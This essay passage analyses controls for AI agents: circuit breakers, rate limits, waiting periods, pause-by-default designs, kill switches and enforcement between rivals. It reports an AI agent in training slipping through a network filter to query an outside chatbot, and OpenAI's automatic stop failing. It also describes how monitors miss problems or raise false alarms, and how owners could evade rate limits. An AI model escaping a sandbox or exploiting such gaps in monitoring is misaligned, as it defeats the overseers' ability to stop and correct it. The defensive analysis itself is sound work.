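China had an even worse experience with a circuit breaker introduced in January 2016. It halted share trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening.

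The two limits were so close together that after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry. Economists call this a magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, traders who can't risk being stuck with their shares sell early as the price nears the limit, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho and colleagues found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the daily upper limit, but saw only weak signs of this near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a five-minute auction and then traded again. Traders there probably had less reason to rush because they knew they could soon trade again.

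AI agents may be more prone to this than people, because they can read the rule and calculate exactly how close they are to the limit. An owner could keep the limit secret, but a hidden limit does not deter anyone, and the slower party would lose the advantage of a visible commitment.

A halt can also fail to start when it is needed. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a false news report led 400 trading agents to push a share's price down by almost 10 per cent. The price-band pause for large companies did not start in any of 300 runs with the false report, probably because the agents sold over several minutes and the average price fell along with the current one. A freeze on the agents' own orders worked much better, but none of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a way to stop trading without first waiting for the language model to answer. Seven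 had released their code, and none of the seven enforced a loss limit outside the model. The model is a poor safeguard when it is itself mistaken. All three models they tested would have sold everything on reading the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

### Rate limits and waiting periods

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed one against computer worms. It would let a computer contact only one new address per second, which is enough for most ordinary use.

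The Slammer worm appeared a few months later. It could infect about 75,000 computers among 4.3 billion possible internet addresses, so an infected machine had to try about 57,000 addresses to find a victim. With a limit of one address per second, that would have taken 16 hours on average, and the number of infected machines would have doubled every 11 hours instead of every 8.5 seconds. Network operators blocked the worm within hours, so the limit would have given them plenty of time. But if only half the machines had had the limit, the worm would still have doubled every 17 seconds among the others, which suggests that a rate limit may achieve very little if some poles ignore it.

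For agents that respond to each other, the condition for a workable correction gives a rough idea of how strict the limit must be. The product of a disturbance's growth rate and the human delay has to stay below 1. If prices rise 27 per cent a round, as the two booksellers' did, and people need 30 minutes to respond, then

shortest safe round = 30 minutes × ln(1.27) ≈ 7.2 minutes

A real limit would need a margin on top of that, so the agents could trade perhaps five times an hour. Many owners would find that too slow. In other cases a limit does not reduce the work done. When Anthropic's agents sent 2.4 million requests to a system that could accept only 117, a strict cap on requests would have let through just as much work.

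Owners can get around a limit on each agent by running more agents. Wang and Saxena's agents decided only once every four minutes, yet a few hundred of them were enough to crash a market. A limit therefore has to cover everything one owner does, and the marketplace has to know who owns each agent. The limit also has to count the right thing, since a cap on the number of commands would not stop an agent from deleting a database with a single command.

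Waiting periods deal with that problem. Certain kinds of action trigger them, such as a payment to a new recipient or the deletion of a backup. The system queues the action, and a person can cancel it until the period ends. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have good reason to suspect fraud.

The waiting period has to be longer than the longest oversight delay. In February 2016, thieves sent false payment orders from the central bank of Bangladesh on a Thursday night, just before the country's Friday and Saturday weekend. By the time staff in Dhaka had worked out what was happening, it was the weekend in New York, where the bank kept the money. The thieves got away with $81 million. A 24-hour waiting period would have run out before anyone could use it, so it makes sense to count only working hours.

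People also have to list beforehand which actions are irreversible. An agent may reach the same result through small steps that are not on the list, such as a hundred modest payments instead of one large one. If nobody checks the queue, the action goes ahead.

### Pausing by default

With most alarm systems, agents carry on until somebody stops them, so a slow response gives them more rounds. If the agents instead stop until somebody lets them continue, a slow response only loses working time. People then have as long as they need to understand the problem, which was the longest part of the delay at Knight Capital.

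OpenAI adopted a partial version of this in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts from the company's monitoring are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the agents can keep working during those 30 minutes, long enough for 50 rounds of 36 seconds each.

An incident on 20 September showed how hard it can be to stop a run. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training used a gap in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

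OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The table compares the September incident with two cases in which a system of that speed stops the run.

| How the run stops | Time from first question to stop | Rounds at 36 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, as on 20 September | 162 minutes | 270 |
| Staff pause it at the 30-minute deadline | 43 minutes | 71 |
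| Software pauses it as soon as the alert fires | 13 minutes | 21 |

The last row shows fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which OpenAI says it is working towards. Almost all the remaining delay would then come from detection, so speeding up the shutdown itself would hardly help.

False alarms matter more when software can stop AI agents automatically. OpenAI already lets monitoring software stop some conversations between its models and its customers' programs. In its guide to this *misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. If each takes half an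 hour to check, the company needs six or seven full-time reviewers for the false alarms alone.

Automatic pauses may be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If one alarm in a hundred is real, pausing at each alarm is justified if the harm a real one would cause is more than about a hundred times the cost of a pause. For example, if a pause holds up $100 worth of work, it is worthwhile when it could prevent harm above roughly $10,000.

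Stopping a whole research programme can delay work by weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The first pause had lasted two weeks, and OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research" after the July attack. These were real incidents, but a few false alarms that caused as much disruption would give any company a strong reason to make its monitors less sensitive. The two pauses also show that a leading company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, at least after a public embarrassment.

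If one pole's defensive agents stop automatically at every severe alert, a rival can trigger an alert and attack while they are idle. OpenAI built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room goes down. That design suits research, where waiting does little harm, but would be dangerous for agents that defend a power grid. Such agents need a reduced fallback mode in which they keep isolating damaged machines but take no action outside their own network.

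### The limits of a kill switch

Politicians have mostly focused on the kill switch itself. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies, but another senator blocked the bill in September. Also in September, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has raised a similar idea for whole markets.

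Stan reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world, and a company may not control all of them. Engineers have also designed these centres to keep going when any one part fails. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that a switch may also do little against irreversible actions, such as a payment an agent has already sent. Many organisations do not even have a switch. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

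Regular testing, as in the California order, is probably the most useful part of these plans. The automatic stop that failed on 20 September had presumably looked adequate until it was needed.

### Who could impose limits on rivals

If one pole slows its agents and its rivals do not, the rivals gain a speed advantage. In the payoff table, any penalty above 1 for removing people would end the race, because each pole would then do better to keep people whatever the other did. The penalty only works if someone can detect a breach and impose it.

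Who can do this depends on the setting, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three. In the simplest, one organisation runs all the agents and can stop any of them. In the next, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can control all of it alone. In the last, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority, and controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

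The operator of a shared venue, such as an exchange or an online marketplace, is in the best position to enforce a speed limit. It sees every action on its own system, can apply one limit to everyone at once, and can exclude anyone who breaks it. But the operator earns more when its customers trade more, and those customers can leave for a venue with looser rules.

A regulator can bind all the venues in its territory, but its power usually ends at the border. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web (2026). This serious threat could persuade a company that wants European customers to build in limits beforehand. Withdrawal is far too slow as an emergency measure, because the Commission would first have to find out what had happened and reach a decision. Regulators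 can do more by setting limits in advance and leaving software to apply them, which is a form of supervisory control.

Companies that rent out computing power could stop a customer's agents by switching off the machines, whatever the agents were trying to do. A few of these companies serve many rival developers, so they could in principle slow several poles at once. But they know little about what their customers' agents are doing, so somebody else would have to tell them when to act. Some also develop AI themselves and would be policing their competitors. They could not stop a pole that has its own data centres, or anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers. No army is likely to let a foreign company have the power to switch off its defences.

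The remaining option is agreements between states. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the target for a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but the forum works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the most dangerous case, but neither country gave the other a way to verify compliance.

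A delay is easier to verify when it is physical. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles needs hours to prepare a launch, and inspectors can see that the two are kept apart. But they can't confirm that a person will have to approve an AI agent's next command, because the agent's owner can change that setting as soon as the inspectors leave.

In cyber operations, response times would give some evidence of whether a person approved an action. If a government's agents strike back two seconds after a break-in, nobody approved that particular strike, and the target can show this from its logs. Two rivals could agree that neither will take any action on the other's network within, say, 24 hours of an incident. A government could cheat by letting its agents decide immediately and delaying the strike until the next day, but its officials would still have a day to call it off.
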